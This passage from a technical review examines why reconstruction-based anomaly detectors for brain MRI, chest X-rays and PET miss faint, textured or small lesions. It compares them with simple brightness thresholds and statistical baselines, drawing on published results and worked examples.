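|---|---|---|---|
| Variational, one pass | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Variational, restoration | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| f-AnoGAN | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Transformer with skips | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Random scores | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Restoration again did better than a single pass on T2 tumors. On T1 scans it no longer marked lesions more accurately, but it was still slightly better at identifying which slices contained one. The stroke result contradicts that of Chen and colleagues, whose one-pass networks had Dice scores close to zero on the same collection. Lagogiannis and colleagues got a best Dice score of 0.20 from a one-pass variational autoencoder, so the earlier gain from restoration may partly reflect weak baselines.

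f-AnoGAN's strong results did not carry over, and neither did the transformer's. On T1 scans, both marked lesions no better than random scores. The retest used each method's original architecture and scored structural similarity instead of brightness differences, so it cannot show which part of either design was responsible.

An autoencoder that reconstructs the features of a pretrained network instead of the pixels has since beaten Baur's scores, with an average precision of 0.51 on tumors in T2-weighted MRI.

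Lagogiannis and colleagues left out FLAIR, the scan type used for all of Baur's results, because most lesions appear bright on it. A test on FLAIR may therefore mainly measure how well a method finds bright objects.

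## Why lesion brightness decides what a pixel difference shows

Claim 3 can fail even when claim 2 holds perfectly, as with the faint lesion in the five-pixel example. The contrast a lesion needs to stand out depends on how large the network's copying errors are elsewhere in the same scan.

### When a removed lesion is visible

If a diseased scan is again the patient's healthy scan plus a lesion, its brightness at pixel $i$ is $x_i + \delta_i$. A network that removes the lesion completely outputs $x_i + e_i$, where $e_i$ is its copying error, so the residual inside the lesion is

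$$r_i = \lvert (x_i + \delta_i) - (x_i + e_i) \rvert = \lvert \delta_i - e_i \rvert$$

At a healthy pixel $j$ the residual is just the copying error, $\lvert e_j \rvert$. The lesion pixel ranks above the healthy one only if

$$\lvert \delta_i - e_i \rvert > \lvert e_j \rvert$$

Meissen, Wiestler and colleagues (2022) state essentially this condition in *On the Pitfalls of Using the Residual Error as Anomaly Score* and add that reconstruction errors are largest at edges between tissues. A lesion's pixel difference therefore has to exceed the largest errors in the scan, which can be many times the average.

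In the following example, healthy tissue has a brightness of 0.45, and the network reconstructs each lesion at exactly that brightness. Its reconstruction error at the edge of a ventricle is 0.08.

| Place | Scan | Reconstruction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy tissue | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Edge of a ventricle | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Faint lesion | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Bright lesion | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
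| Dark lesion | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

A threshold of 0.10 marks only the bright and dark lesions. To detect the faint lesion, the threshold has to drop below 0.05, and it then marks the edges too. The network's error inside the faint lesion can also raise or lower the residual there. If the network reconstructs the lesion as 0.42, the residual rises to 0.08, and if it reconstructs it as 0.48, the residual falls to 0.02.

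The number of edge pixels also affects average precision. A round lesion with a radius of 20 pixels covers about 1,257 pixels. If 3,000 edge pixels in the slice have larger residuals than any lesion pixel, average precision is only about 0.16, even if every other healthy pixel ranks below the lesion.

### Painted discs on healthy brains

Meissen and colleagues measured how much brightness matters by painting artificial lesions on healthy scans. They used 800 T2 scans of healthy young adults from a public challenge, with brightness scaled to between 0 and 1 and averaging 0.446 outside the empty background. They kept 40% of the scans for testing and used the central slice of each. On every test slice, they painted a disc of uniform brightness, with a radius of 20 pixels, at a random place inside the brain. They repeated the test for brightness values from 0 to 1.

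Testing claim 3 alone requires a network that never copies a lesion. They simulated one by blurring the original healthy slice and using the result as the reconstruction. This reconstruction contains no trace of the disc but has errors like those of a real network. For example, if a row of four pixels is 0.45, 0.45, 0.85, 0.85, and the blur gives each pixel half of its own value and a quarter of each neighbor's, the row becomes 0.45, 0.55, 0.75, 0.85. The two middle pixels, where the brightness changes, are wrong by 0.10, and the others are correct.

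Meissen and colleagues varied the strength of the blur, set by its width $\sigma$, from 0 to 5 pixels. When $\sigma$ is below about 0.25, more than 95% of the weight stays on the central pixel and the image hardly changes. Above that, average precision fell steeply for discs with a brightness between 0.2 and 0.6, even when the blur was slight. Very bright discs remained easier to find.

This blind spot is around the average brightness of the brain. A disc with brightness 0.45 usually covers tissue of about the same brightness, so its contrast is small. Few healthy pixels in these scans are brighter than 0.6, so a disc with brightness 0.90 contrasts with nearly any tissue it covers.

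Meissen and colleagues predicted that the blind spot would grow if healthy tissue covered a wider range of brightness. They tested this with histogram equalization, a common contrast adjustment that replaces each pixel's brightness with its rank in the brain, so a value of 0.95 means the pixel is brighter than about 95% of the brain. Healthy tissue then covered the whole brightness range evenly, and the loss of precision spread symmetrically over that range.

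A short calculation accounts for the symmetry. If the healthy values under a disc are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a disc of brightness $I$ differs from them on average by

$$\frac{I^2 + (1 - I)^2}{2}$$

This is 0.25 for a disc of 0.5 and 0.50 for a disc of 0 or 1. Bright discs lose the special advantage they had on the original scans, because the adjustment stretches healthy tissue into the bright part of the range.

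### Scrambled tissue

A radiologist also notices texture, the pattern that neighboring pixels form. To test whether residuals pick it up, Meissen and colleagues made three kinds of anomaly that changed the texture inside the disc but left its overall brightness nearly the same. The first squeezed the tissue inward, so that a pixel 5 pixels from the center took its value from a point 8.75 pixels out. The second magnified the center, so that the same pixel took its value from a point 1.25 pixels out. The third shuffled all the pixels in the disc at random.

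The distorted discs were hard to detect. Shuffling destroys all the anatomy inside a disc, yet the shuffled discs were no easier to find than a flat disc with a brightness of 0.44, about the average for the brain.

Subtraction compares each pixel only with the same pixel in the reconstruction, so it ignores how neighboring pixels are arranged. If the network reconstructs a healthy row of 0.40, 0.50, 0.40, 0.50 where the scan has the shuffled row 0.50, 0.40, 0.50, 0.40, every residual is 0.10, which a slight error at an edge would also produce. A disease that scrambles tissue without making it much brighter or darker can therefore go unnoticed, even if the network reconstructs the rest of the brain well. Some scores try to address this by comparing patches instead of single pixels.

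### Trained networks in place of the blur

Meissen and colleagues then replaced the blur with autoencoders trained on the healthy scans. Some had dense codes of several lengths, others had spatial codes, and one was a large codebook network (VQ-VAE) known for sharp reconstructions. The codebook network represented each slice with 327,680 numbers, five times the slice's pixel count, although its codebook restricted their values.

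They ran the test in two ways. In the first, they gave the network the healthy slice and subtracted its output from the slice with the disc. The network could not copy a disc it never received, so this tested only claim 3. In the second, they gave the network the slice with the disc, as would happen in a hospital, so claims 2 and 3 both had to hold.

With the healthy slice as input, the curves resembled those from the blur and dropped clearly for discs with an intensity of about 0.4. The codebook network did about as well as a blur of 0.61 pixels. The plain autoencoders matched a blur of 5.0 pixels, the strongest Meissen and colleagues tried, so their errors may have been equivalent to an even stronger blur. Autoencoders with longer codes did slightly better because they copied healthy tissue more accurately.

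With the abnormal slice as input, the ranking of the plain autoencoders reversed, so those with longer codes did worse. The codebook network's performance fell the most. It still detected very bright discs well, but its precision dropped quickly as the discs became less bright. Its reconstructions contained the discs, and even the plain autoencoder with a 128-number code had begun to copy them, drawing a slightly enlarged ventricle in response to a disc.

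The reversal follows if we allow for partial copying. If a network copies a share $c$ of a lesion's contrast and its largest error on healthy tissue is $e$, the lesion is visible only when

$$(1 - c)\,\lvert \delta \rvert > e, \quad \text{or} \quad \lvert \delta \rvert > \frac{e}{1 - c}$$

The table applies this formula to two invented networks.

| Network | Share of lesion copied | Largest error | Faintest visible lesion, healthy input | Faintest visible lesion, abnormal input |
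|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurry | 10% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.089 |
| Sharp | 80% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The sharp network is four times as sensitive if it never sees the lesion, and less sensitive than the blurry one if it does.

### How far the disc results carry over

Meissen and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial discs do not represent all real disease, such as structures of abnormal size. Real lesions also have gradual borders, vary in size and push surrounding tissue aside, whereas every disc was flat, sharp-edged and the same size.

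A working system could have a narrower or wider blind spot than the one they measured. They scored raw residuals, while most groups clean the residual map first. A median filter removes thin lines of error along edges and leaves a disc 40 pixels wide almost intact, so it would help with large lesions but delete small ones. The training and test scans also came from the same collection of young adults, so a working system would probably miss more lesions in older patients or in scans from another hospital's scanner.

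The experiment also gave equal weight to every level of brightness, but real lesions are not spread evenly across those levels. Meissen and colleagues plotted the brightness of healthy and abnormal voxels in the FLAIR scans of BraTS, MSLUB, MSSEG2015 and a collection of white matter hyperintensities (WMH), bright spots common in older people. In all four, the abnormal voxels tended to be brighter. The blind spot therefore has little effect on results in the tests that researchers use most often, and those tests cannot reveal it.

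### A detector that trains nothing

A year earlier, Meissen, Kaissis and Rueckert (2021), in *Challenging Current Semi-Supervised Anomaly Segmentation Methods for Brain MRI*, asked how much the networks improve on using the scan's brightness alone. Their detector has no network and needs no healthy scans. It removes the skull from a FLAIR scan, aligns the brain to a template so that others can compare results, and applies histogram equalization to the brain. The adjusted scan is the anomaly map, and the brightest voxels count as the most abnormal. The only cleaning step deletes connected regions smaller than 20 voxels.

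They compared it with published scores in two settings. To match Baur and colleagues, they used 111 slices per brain, reduced to 128 × 128 pixels. To match the transformer system of Pinaya and colleagues, they used four slices near the middle of the brain at 224 × 224 pixels. The table gives the best possible Dice scores.

| Test set | Setting | FLAIR brightness | Best network in the comparison |
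|---|---|---|---|
| MSLUB | 111 slices | 0.374 | 0.333 (variational, restoration) |
| MSSEG2015 | 111 slices | 0.431 | 0.342 (f-AnoGAN) |
| BraTS | 4 slices | 0.738 | 0.759 (transformer) |
| MSLUB | 4 slices | 0.613 | 0.465 (transformer) |
| WMH | 4 slices | 0.557 | 0.441 (transformer) |

The detector beat every network on multiple sclerosis and white matter lesions and came close on tumors. Its advantage was smaller by average precision. It was slightly behind the variational autoencoder with restoration on MSLUB (0.271 against 0.275) and slightly ahead of f-AnoGAN on MSSEG2015 (0.262 against 0.255). The 111-slice results suggest that brightness alone did about as well as the best networks and better than most of the others.

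Meissen and colleagues suggest that the networks had not learned healthy anatomy in any useful way, and that subtracting a reconstruction made the anomaly map worse. Their evidence is that the best networks in Baur's comparison produced almost textureless reconstructions. In the extreme case, a network would draw the whole brain in one uniform gray, $\hat{x}_i = 0.45$. If we keep only the positive differences, as Baur and colleagues did for multiple sclerosis, pixels of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90 get residuals of 0, 0.15 and 0.45. The residuals rank the pixels in the same order as their original brightness, so thresholding the residual map is the same as thresholding the scan.

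This would also help explain why networks with larger errors on healthy tissue often segmented tumors better. A poor reconstruction leaves most of the scan's brightness in the residual map, and on FLAIR, brightness alone is a good guide to tumors.

### What the brightness detector cannot do

Meissen and colleagues copied the networks' scores from the original papers because the training scans were not public, so the comparison is inexact. They tested on the 2020 edition of BraTS, while Pinaya's group used the 2017 edition. The two groups aligned brains to different templates and therefore used slightly different slices. Pinaya's group left the skull in place, except on BraTS, where the scans come with it already removed.

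Slice selection and resolution affected the scores more than the choice of method did. The same brightness detector scored 0.374 on MSLUB with 111 slices and 0.613 with four. On BraTS, it scored 0.666 and 0.738. The lesion outlines also depended on a cutoff, because aligning them to the template gave their border pixels fractional values. A radiologist found a cutoff of 0.4 acceptable, but Meissen and colleagues used 0.9 to match Baur, which makes every lesion slightly smaller and penalizes methods that mark larger areas.

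Histogram equalization imposes a more basic limit. It ranks the voxels within each brain, so a threshold of 0.98 marks about the brightest 2% of every brain, healthy or diseased. For a patient whose lesions fill 0.5% of the brain, the Dice score cannot exceed 2 × 0.5 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.40. The detector also marks about as many voxels in a healthy person as in a patient, apart from the small regions that the cleaning step deletes. It can therefore outline lesions in a scan that has them, but it is poorly suited to deciding which scans do. All the scans in these tests came from patients, so the scores do not reflect this weakness.

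The detector also finds only bright lesions. Meissen and colleagues accept this but argue that residual-based methods also make strong assumptions, and that keeping only positive differences uses the same prior knowledge less effectively.

In principle, a network can find lesions that a brightness threshold cannot. Suppose gray matter has a brightness of 0.60, white matter 0.45, and a lesion in white matter 0.60. A threshold cannot separate this lesion from healthy gray matter, but a good reconstruction shows 0.45 where the lesion lies, leaving a residual of 0.15. The network's errors have to stay well below 0.15 for the lesion to be detectable. Reconstruction errors therefore most easily hide the lesions that only a network could find, which have ordinary brightness in the wrong place.

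### Simple statistics instead of a network

*Simple statistical methods for unsupervised brain anomaly detection on MRI* (Saase and colleagues, 2020) compared a 3D convolutional autoencoder with much simpler models, including voxel-wise statistics, using 395 cases for training and 44 for testing. The simple models performed as well as the autoencoder and could be more accurate on small lesions.

A voxel-wise model does learn from healthy scans, unlike the FLAIR threshold. After aligning all the brains, it records the average brightness $\mu_i$ at each position and, in the usual version, the standard deviation $s_i$ among healthy people. A new scan gets the score

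$$z_i = \frac{\lvert x_i - \mu_i \rvert}{s_i}$$

Dividing by $s_i$ can reveal a lesion that the plain difference hides. Suppose a ventricle's edge differs from the average by 0.08 where healthy people vary by 0.08, and a faint lesion differs by 0.05 where they vary by only 0.01. The plain difference ranks the edge higher, but $z$ is 1 for the edge and 5 for the lesion. Dividing by $s_i$ works less well where the folds of the cortex do not line up between healthy people, because $s_i$ is large there and a lesion needs strong contrast to show.

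The 44 test cases are too few to establish which approach is better in general. But like the FLAIR baseline, the result shows that researchers need to demonstrate a network's advantage over a simpler method on each type of scan.

### Retests on equal terms

Kascenas, Sanchez and colleagues (2023), in *The role of noise in denoising models for anomaly detection*, avoided copied scores by running the FLAIR threshold and the networks on the same 251 BraTS patients with the same median filter. The networks were trained on tumor-free slices from 938 other patients and used all four types of MRI, whereas the threshold used only FLAIR.

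| Method | Average precision | Best Dice |
|---|---|---|
| f-AnoGAN | 0.365 | 0.449 |
| Variational, one pass | 0.555 | 0.548 |
| Diffusion, reconstruction | 0.653 | 0.610 |
| Variational, restoration | 0.750 | 0.689 |
| FLAIR brightness | 0.798 | 0.749 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.833 | 0.773 |
| Supervised network | 0.972 | 0.914 |

The threshold beat every unsupervised network except the denoising autoencoder, which learns to remove coarse artificial noise from healthy scans. The autoencoder beat the threshold by only 0.035 in average precision and 0.024 in Dice, even though it had three more types of scan to work with. Kascenas, Pugeault and O'Neil (2022), who proposed the network in *Denoising Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI*, describe its errors as generalizing to hyperintense lesions, which is a narrower claim than finding any disease.

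Cai and colleagues added the FLAIR threshold to their *MedIAnomaly* benchmark, where it had the second-best Dice score on BraTS, ahead of methods based on diffusion models. They recommend including it whenever the target lesions differ strongly in brightness from healthy tissue. *Constrained unsupervised anomaly segmentation* (2022) had already conceded that existing detectors mark only hyperintense regions and that its own method still does so. In one example, the method correctly left some bright healthy tissue unmarked, which the paper presents as a partial improvement.

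In an earlier comparison, *Modeling healthy anatomy with artificial intelligence for unsupervised anomaly detection*, an autoencoder with skip connections outperformed naive thresholding on five datasets, with F1 scores (equivalent to Dice) of 17–62% compared with 6.4–15%. Part of the gap may come from how the thresholding was done. Meissen's group equalized each scan before thresholding because scanners differ in contrast. Without that step, a fixed cutoff would have to suit every scanner.

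The type of scan also matters. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee (2026), in *MIRTO*, tested four detectors on T2 scans from 312 BraTS patients. On T2, healthy fluid is as bright as many tumors. Three of the detectors subtract a reconstruction or a corrected version of the scan, and the fourth compares image features with stored healthy examples. For a fair comparison, they chose thresholds at which every detector wrongly marked the same average volume of healthy tissue, such as 20 cm³ per scan.

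At that setting, thresholding T2 brightness scored 0.44 to 0.46 lower in Dice than the three residual methods. Knowledge of healthy anatomy makes a large difference on T2 because a threshold marks the ventricles, whereas a network that has learned where fluid belongs can reconstruct them with little residual.

Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee also thresholded the same patients' FLAIR scans, which the networks had never received. FLAIR brightness beat all three residual methods in AUROC and average precision when they calculated these measures for each patient and then averaged them. It lost when they pooled the voxels of all patients, and it never had the best Dice score.

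An example with two patients shows how both can be true. In patient A, healthy voxels score up to 1.5 and the tumor scores 2. In patient B, healthy voxels score up to 3 and the tumor scores 4. The tumor scores above all healthy voxels within each patient, but B's brightest healthy voxels score above A's tumor, so no single threshold works for both. Meissen's best Dice scores also came from one threshold per dataset. However, equalizing each brain's histogram puts patients on a common scale more strongly than *MIRTO*'s adjustment, which subtracts the average brightness and divides by the standard deviation.

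### Size as well as brightness

Whether a tumor shows also depends on its size. In the same experiment, Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee modeled which of 472 separate tumor regions larger than 50 mm³ each method found. Volume was by far the strongest predictor, and contrast on T2 had a clear independent effect for only one of the three residual methods. These methods found more than 90% of the large regions but at most 12 of the 165 small ones.

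The missed regions give some direct evidence about claim 3. For each residual method, 123 to 137 of them scored above the median of the patient's healthy tissue but below the threshold, and only 9 to 17 did not score above that median. In most cases the method had registered something unusual, but ordinary errors elsewhere were as large. About half of healthy voxels also score above the median, however, so some of these regions may have had only a trace of a signal.

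The weak effect of contrast is compatible with the disc experiments. Gliomas are usually bright on T2, so few lesions in the sample matched the brightness of their surroundings, whereas the discs were all the same size and varied only in brightness.

Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, trained six methods on nearly 3,000 healthy scans each of T1 and T2, then tested them on tumors, strokes, multiple sclerosis and white matter hyperintensities. Dice scores ranged from about 0.03 to 0.65. The methods did best on large and hyperintense lesions, and missed small and low-contrast ones more often.

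They also cut the T1 training set to 92 people, 3% of its size, and Dice scores on the validation scans hardly changed for any retrained method except one. This is weak evidence that the methods rely mainly on brightness rather than on detailed knowledge of healthy anatomy, because 92 scans still supply about 7,000 slices, which may be enough to learn what a typical brain looks like.

### Dark lesions and lesions that match their surroundings

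The absolute residual can find a dark lesion, as the example with a lesion of 0.05 showed, but a threshold for bright voxels cannot. In computed tomography (CT) of the head, fresh bleeding is bright and tissue damaged by a blocked artery is usually dark, so Kascenas and colleagues left the threshold baseline out of their CT comparison. Their denoising autoencoder reached an average precision of 0.693, compared with 0.382 for a one-pass variational autoencoder and 0.817 for a supervised network.

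That result is weaker evidence about dark lesions than it seems. The score combined all the lesions, and bright ones probably dominated it, because 104 of the 114 test scans contained bleeding and only 23 contained damage from a blocked artery. Kascenas and colleagues noticed that the network's weaker signals sometimes corresponded to damage from a blocked artery and sometimes to false alarms.

Combining several types of MRI gives a lesion more chances to contrast with healthy tissue. Meissen and colleagues proposed this in 2022 as a direction for research. Whether it helps depends on how the residuals are combined. Kascenas and colleagues average them over four MRI types. A lesion that adds 0.25 on FLAIR and nothing on the others would stand out on FLAIR alone, but its average residual is about 0.06, which is less than an edge error of 0.08 that occurs on all four.

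Replacing pixel subtraction with another kind of comparison may not be enough to detect a lesion that has almost no contrast on the available scan. *Toward Training-Free Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection in 3D Medical Images* (2026) describes a detector that compares features a large pretrained network computes for small 3D blocks, without reconstructing anything. It beat reconstruction methods on most measures for brain metastases (tumors that have spread from elsewhere in the body), but it performed poorly on T1 scans because the metastases had low contrast with the neighboring tissue.

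## Chest X-rays, PET scans, mammograms and diffuse brain disease

Bright lesions on FLAIR are the easiest targets for a method that subtracts the reconstruction from the original scan. In other scans, the abnormality may be a haze behind the ribs on a chest X-ray, a slight loss of activity across part of the brain on PET, a speck smaller than a millimeter on a mammogram, or a shrunken structure of ordinary brightness. The disease and the network determine which of the three claims fails.

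### Chest X-rays: copied, blurred or misaligned

In a chest X-ray, the ribs, heart, blood vessels and diaphragm overlap in one flat image. A lung opacity, a hazy white area that pneumonia can cause, lies among these structures and is often no brighter than they are.

Bercea, Rueckert and Schnabel (2022), in *What do we learn?*, trained several networks on 8,154 normal chest X-rays of 128 × 128 pixels. They tested how well each network separated other normal X-rays from those of patients with COVID-19 or a lung opacity. The table also gives the structural similarity between normal X-rays and their reconstructions.

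| Network | Similarity, normal X-rays | AUROC, COVID-19 | AUROC, lung opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, spatial code | 0.949 | 0.559 | 0.562 |
| Variational | 0.752 | 0.448 | 0.397 |
| Variational, stronger penalty ($\beta$-VAE) | 0.613 | 0.774 | 0.696 |
| Adversarial | 0.652 | 0.685 | 0.649 |
| Denoising | 0.965 | 0.951 | 0.826 |
| Deformable | 0.839 | 0.868 | 0.839 |

The plain network with a spatial code is a counterexample to claim 2. It reconstructed the diseased areas along with everything else, and in one example, subtracting the reconstruction from the original image left almost nothing. It also reconstructed an implanted medical device.

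Claim 1 fails for the variational networks. Their reconstructions lacked details such as the ribs, so large errors appeared all over healthy lungs and hid the errors in the diseased areas. The standard version ranked diseased X-rays as more normal than healthy ones. One possible reason is that an opacity covers the ribs and vessels behind it, which leaves less detail to reconstruct incorrectly, but Bercea and colleagues did not test this.

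The adversarial network replaced disease with healthy-looking lung, as claim 2 requires. But the shapes it generated did not match the patient's own anatomy, so subtracting its output from the original image left errors along healthy structures too.

Of these four networks, the one that copied normal X-rays least accurately was the best at detecting disease. Bercea and colleagues attribute this trade-off to network depth. Shallow networks kept enough spatial detail to copy nearly anything, even photographs of celebrities. Deep networks turned a celebrity's face into something like a chest X-ray, but lost the ribs.

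They also trained the networks on smaller chest X-rays and tested them on images of other body parts and on chest CT slices. The spatial network reconstructed the structure of these images very well, yet its AUROC was at least 0.92 for every category, so a high detection score does not prove that a network has learned what a chest looks like. The variational network had an AUROC of only 0.140 on the chest CT slices, which are smoother than X-rays and left smaller errors. This fits the complexity bias seen with particle jets.

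### Bending the reconstruction to fit the patient

The deformable autoencoder in the last row of the table first uses a deep network with a code of 128 numbers to generate an image of a healthy chest. A second part then estimates a deformation field, which gives the distance and direction to move each pixel so that the ribs and organ borders line up with the patient's.

Skip connections would also restore the alignment, but they let the network copy an opacity from the input. Moving the reconstruction's pixels is safer because it can shift a rib to the right place but can't easily produce a white patch that the healthy reconstruction lacks.

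The two parts have different losses. The first combines the squared error with a perceptual loss, which compares the images' features in a pretrained network. The second rewards local patterns that match and penalizes large movements:

$$L_{\text{warp}} = \text{LNCC}(x_{\text{warp}}, x) + \beta \lVert \Phi \rVert^2$$

Here $\Phi$ is the deformation field, $x_{\text{warp}}$ is the deformed reconstruction, and LNCC is a local correlation measure, used so that a better match lowers the loss. Bercea and colleagues raised the weight $\beta$ from 0.001 to 3 during training to keep the network from relying on large deformations.

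Removing the deformation lowered the AUROC from 0.868 to 0.734 for COVID-19 and from 0.839 to 0.660 for lung opacity. Removing the perceptual loss as well lowered them to 0.681 and 0.598.

The remedy is still far from a usable screening tool. A threshold low enough to catch 95% of the COVID-19 cases also flagged 58% of the healthy people. Among diseased X-rays, those with very small abnormalities, which are barely visible at 128 × 128 pixels, scored lowest. Pacemakers, printed text and doctors' marks on X-rays labeled normal often produced larger errors than small lesions did.

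Deformation can also break claim 2 in a new way. If the deformation field is too flexible, it can stretch a healthy heart to match an enlarged one, which removes the disease from the residual. Bercea and colleagues acknowledge that unconstrained deformation could hide abnormalities.

The denoising network did better on COVID-19 and about as well on opacities. It copied nearly everything and removed only what resembled its artificial training noise. In one patient almost the whole left lung was opaque, which looked nothing like that noise, and the network missed it.

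### Why ribs and organ edges drown an opacity

Reconstruction errors are largest at edges. A chest X-ray has many edges, and their number and sharpness vary from person to person. The image's anomaly score is the sum of these errors, so ordinary variation at the edges can outweigh the error from an opacity.

Suppose an X-ray has 600 edge pixels, and an opacity covers 150 pixels inside the lung. In the patient, the network's reconstruction error is 0.08 at each edge pixel and 0.10 at each opacity pixel. In a healthy person whose ribs it fits less well, the error is 0.10 at each edge pixel and 0.02 at each of the corresponding 150 lung pixels. Over these pixels, the absolute errors sum to 63 in both X-rays.

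| Sum of squared errors | Healthy person | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| 600 edge pixels | 6.00 | 3.84 |
| 150 lung pixels | 0.06 | 1.50 |
| Total | 6.06 | 5.34 |

The healthy person gets the higher score, although the network removed the opacity. Claim 3 fails.

Mao, Xue and colleagues (2020), in *Abnormality Detection in Chest X-Ray Images Using Uncertainty Prediction Autoencoders*, proposed dividing each error by the error one would expect at that place. Their network has two outputs for each pixel $i$, the reconstruction $\hat{x}_i$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_i^2$. It learns both from normal X-rays by minimizing the average over all pixels of

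$$\frac{(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} + \ln \sigma_i^2$$

A large $\sigma_i^2$ shrinks the first term, and the second term stops the network from predicting a large value everywhere. For a pixel with squared error $e^2$, the sum is smallest when $\sigma_i^2 = e^2$. The network therefore learns to predict its own typical squared error without edge labels. The anomaly score for a new X-ray is the average of the first term alone.

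If the network in the example has learned an uncertainty of 0.08² at edges and 0.02² inside the lung, the healthy person's total becomes 600 × 1.56 + 150 × 1, or about 1,090. The patient's becomes 600 × 1 + 150 × 25 = 4,350, so the patient now correctly ranks higher.

Mao and colleagues tested this on RSNA with a code of 16 numbers. Training with the new loss but scoring by the ordinary error gave an AUROC of 0.68, about the same as a plain autoencoder. Dividing the error by the predicted uncertainty raised the AUROC substantially, so the gain came from the score, not from better reconstructions. *Dual-Distribution Discrepancy for Anomaly Detection in Chest X-Rays* (2022) used the same predicted uncertainty to refine a different anomaly score.

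Dividing the error by the uncertainty works only if the uncertainty stays low on diseased tissue, and training on normal images doesn't guarantee this. Mao and colleagues found that it usually stayed low inside the lungs, probably because the network had learned that lung tissue is easy to reconstruct. If an abnormality lies along an edge, such as a little fluid above the diaphragm, its error would be divided by a large number and it could be missed. And if the network reproduces an opacity exactly, the error is zero whatever the divisor.

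### A favorable chest X-ray study

Nakao, Hanaoka and colleagues reported some of the best evidence for the method in *Unsupervised Deep Anomaly Detection in Chest Radiographs* (2021). They trained a variational autoencoder with added adversarial networks on 6,853 normal X-rays from RSNA, at 256 × 256 pixels. The residual maps located a lung mass, fluid around the lungs, swollen lymph nodes, an enlarged heart and a heart on the wrong side of the chest, although the network had no labels for any of these. However, the maps are selected examples, and the study did not measure localization against expert outlines.

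Nakao and colleagues compared the reconstruction error with the length of the latent vector, $\lVert f(x) \rVert$, as scores for whole images. Training pushes the codes of normal images toward a standard Gaussian centered at zero, so the code of an unusual image may lie farther from zero. Over all abnormal X-rays, the AUROC was 0.630 for the reconstruction error and 0.752 for the latent vector length. They suggest that slight deviations along the chest and body outline weakened the reconstruction-error score, which would again be a failure of claim 3.

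Even the better score is weaker evidence than it appears, because Nakao and colleagues chose when to stop training by the latent score's AUROC on a validation set with 6,631 abnormal X-rays. This favors the latent score and requires labeled examples of disease.

A detector could also score well on this collection by recognizing the direction in which an X-ray was taken. Technicians take most chest X-rays from back to front, but often go from front to back when a patient is too ill to stand. By the study's counts, 18% of the normal X-rays were front-to-back, compared with 77% of those with opacities and 59% of all abnormal ones. A rule that flags every front-to-back X-ray without looking at the lungs would have an AUROC of 0.79 for opacities and 0.70 for all abnormalities. The latent score reached 0.838 and 0.752, and the reconstruction error did worse than the rule.

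Nobody has shown that the network relied on this difference. But the X-rays with the longest latent vectors included rotated images, color-inverted images, and badly centered images that were mostly of children, so the network's score depends on how an image was taken. Other tests on RSNA, including Mao's, have the same problem.

Tang, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Abnormal Chest X-ray Identification With Generative Adversarial One-Class Classifier*, earlier reported an AUROC of 0.841 on a larger collection from the US National Institutes of Health, also after training only on normal X-rays. Nakao and colleagues avoided the full collection because a program had generated its disease labels from radiologists' reports, and they considered those labels much less accurate.

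### PET: a faint loss over a wide area

On an FDG PET scan, Alzheimer's disease appears as a partial dimming without a sharp border, because the affected tissue takes up less glucose. The dimmed tissue is still as bright as some normal tissue elsewhere in the brain, and uptake also varies among healthy people. The main difficulty is therefore the one described in claim 3.

The signal was faint in *Unsupervised anomaly detection using Bayesian flow networks* (Roy, Dorent and Burgos, 2025). They simulated the disease by lowering uptake by 30% in healthy scans, and scaled brightness from −1 to 1. They marked abnormal pixels using a threshold of 0.05, chosen to reflect the size of the simulated drop. Their variational autoencoder had a mean squared error of 0.017 on healthy scans, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.13, more than twice the threshold.

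Solal, Hassanaly and Burgos (2023), in *Leveraging healthy population variability in deep learning unsupervised anomaly detection*, tried to allow for healthy variation. As in voxel-wise statistics, they divided by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the healthy training scans, but they compared each scan with its own reconstruction instead of the healthy average:

$$\tilde{z}_i = \frac{x_i - \hat{x}_i}{\sigma_i}$$

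The score gives a natural threshold, such as 1.5 standard deviations, in a form that clinicians already use.

Solal and colleagues trained a 3D variational autoencoder on 452 healthy scans and simulated a 30% loss in 50 others. The average correlation with the true map of the altered area was 0.487 for the new score and 0.441 for the plain difference. The gain was small, and both maps matched the altered area only moderately. They say that errors caused by an imperfect network remain hard to tell from disease.

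One weakness of $\tilde{z}$ is that $\sigma_i$ measures how much healthy people differ, which may be much more than the network's usual error. Suppose uptake at one voxel varies by 0.10 between healthy people, but the network reconstructs each person's value to within 0.02. A drop of 0.06 that the network does not reproduce is three times its usual error, yet $\tilde{z}$ is only 0.6.

Senellart and colleagues, from the same group, later corrected this by using the network's residuals on a separate set of healthy scans. At each voxel, they subtracted the average healthy residual and divided by the standard deviation of the healthy residuals. In the example, the score becomes 3. Subtracting the average also removes errors that the network makes in everyone, such as reconstructing one region too bright.

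Roy and colleagues instead changed the network. A Bayesian flow network, like a diffusion model, builds an image in steps from a noisy start. Their version, AnoBFN, also mixes the patient's scan back in at each step, with less weight wherever the scan differs from the network's prediction. The table gives results for 80 healthy scans and their simulated diseased versions.

| Network | Error on healthy scans (× 10⁻³) | Average precision |
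|---|---|---|
| f-AnoGAN | 31.70 | 0.214 |
| Variational | 17.02 | 0.281 |
| Diffusion | 8.72 | 0.264 |
| AnoBFN without the patient's scan mixed in | 23.53 | 0.290 |
| AnoBFN | 9.67 | 0.482 |

The diffusion model reproduced healthy scans best but detected the simulated disease slightly worse than the variational autoencoder. In the example Roy and colleagues show, its output closely matched the diseased scan, so claim 2 at least partly failed. AnoBFN kept the patient's anatomy almost as well and still restored much of the lost uptake.

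*Unsupervised Brain Anomaly Detection as a Bayesian Inverse Problem with Diffusion Prior* (2026) estimates the map of abnormal pixels directly, together with the healthy image, rather than by subtraction. With a stronger simulated loss of 50%, its method beat the best competing method by 3.8 points in Dice and 3.4 in average precision.

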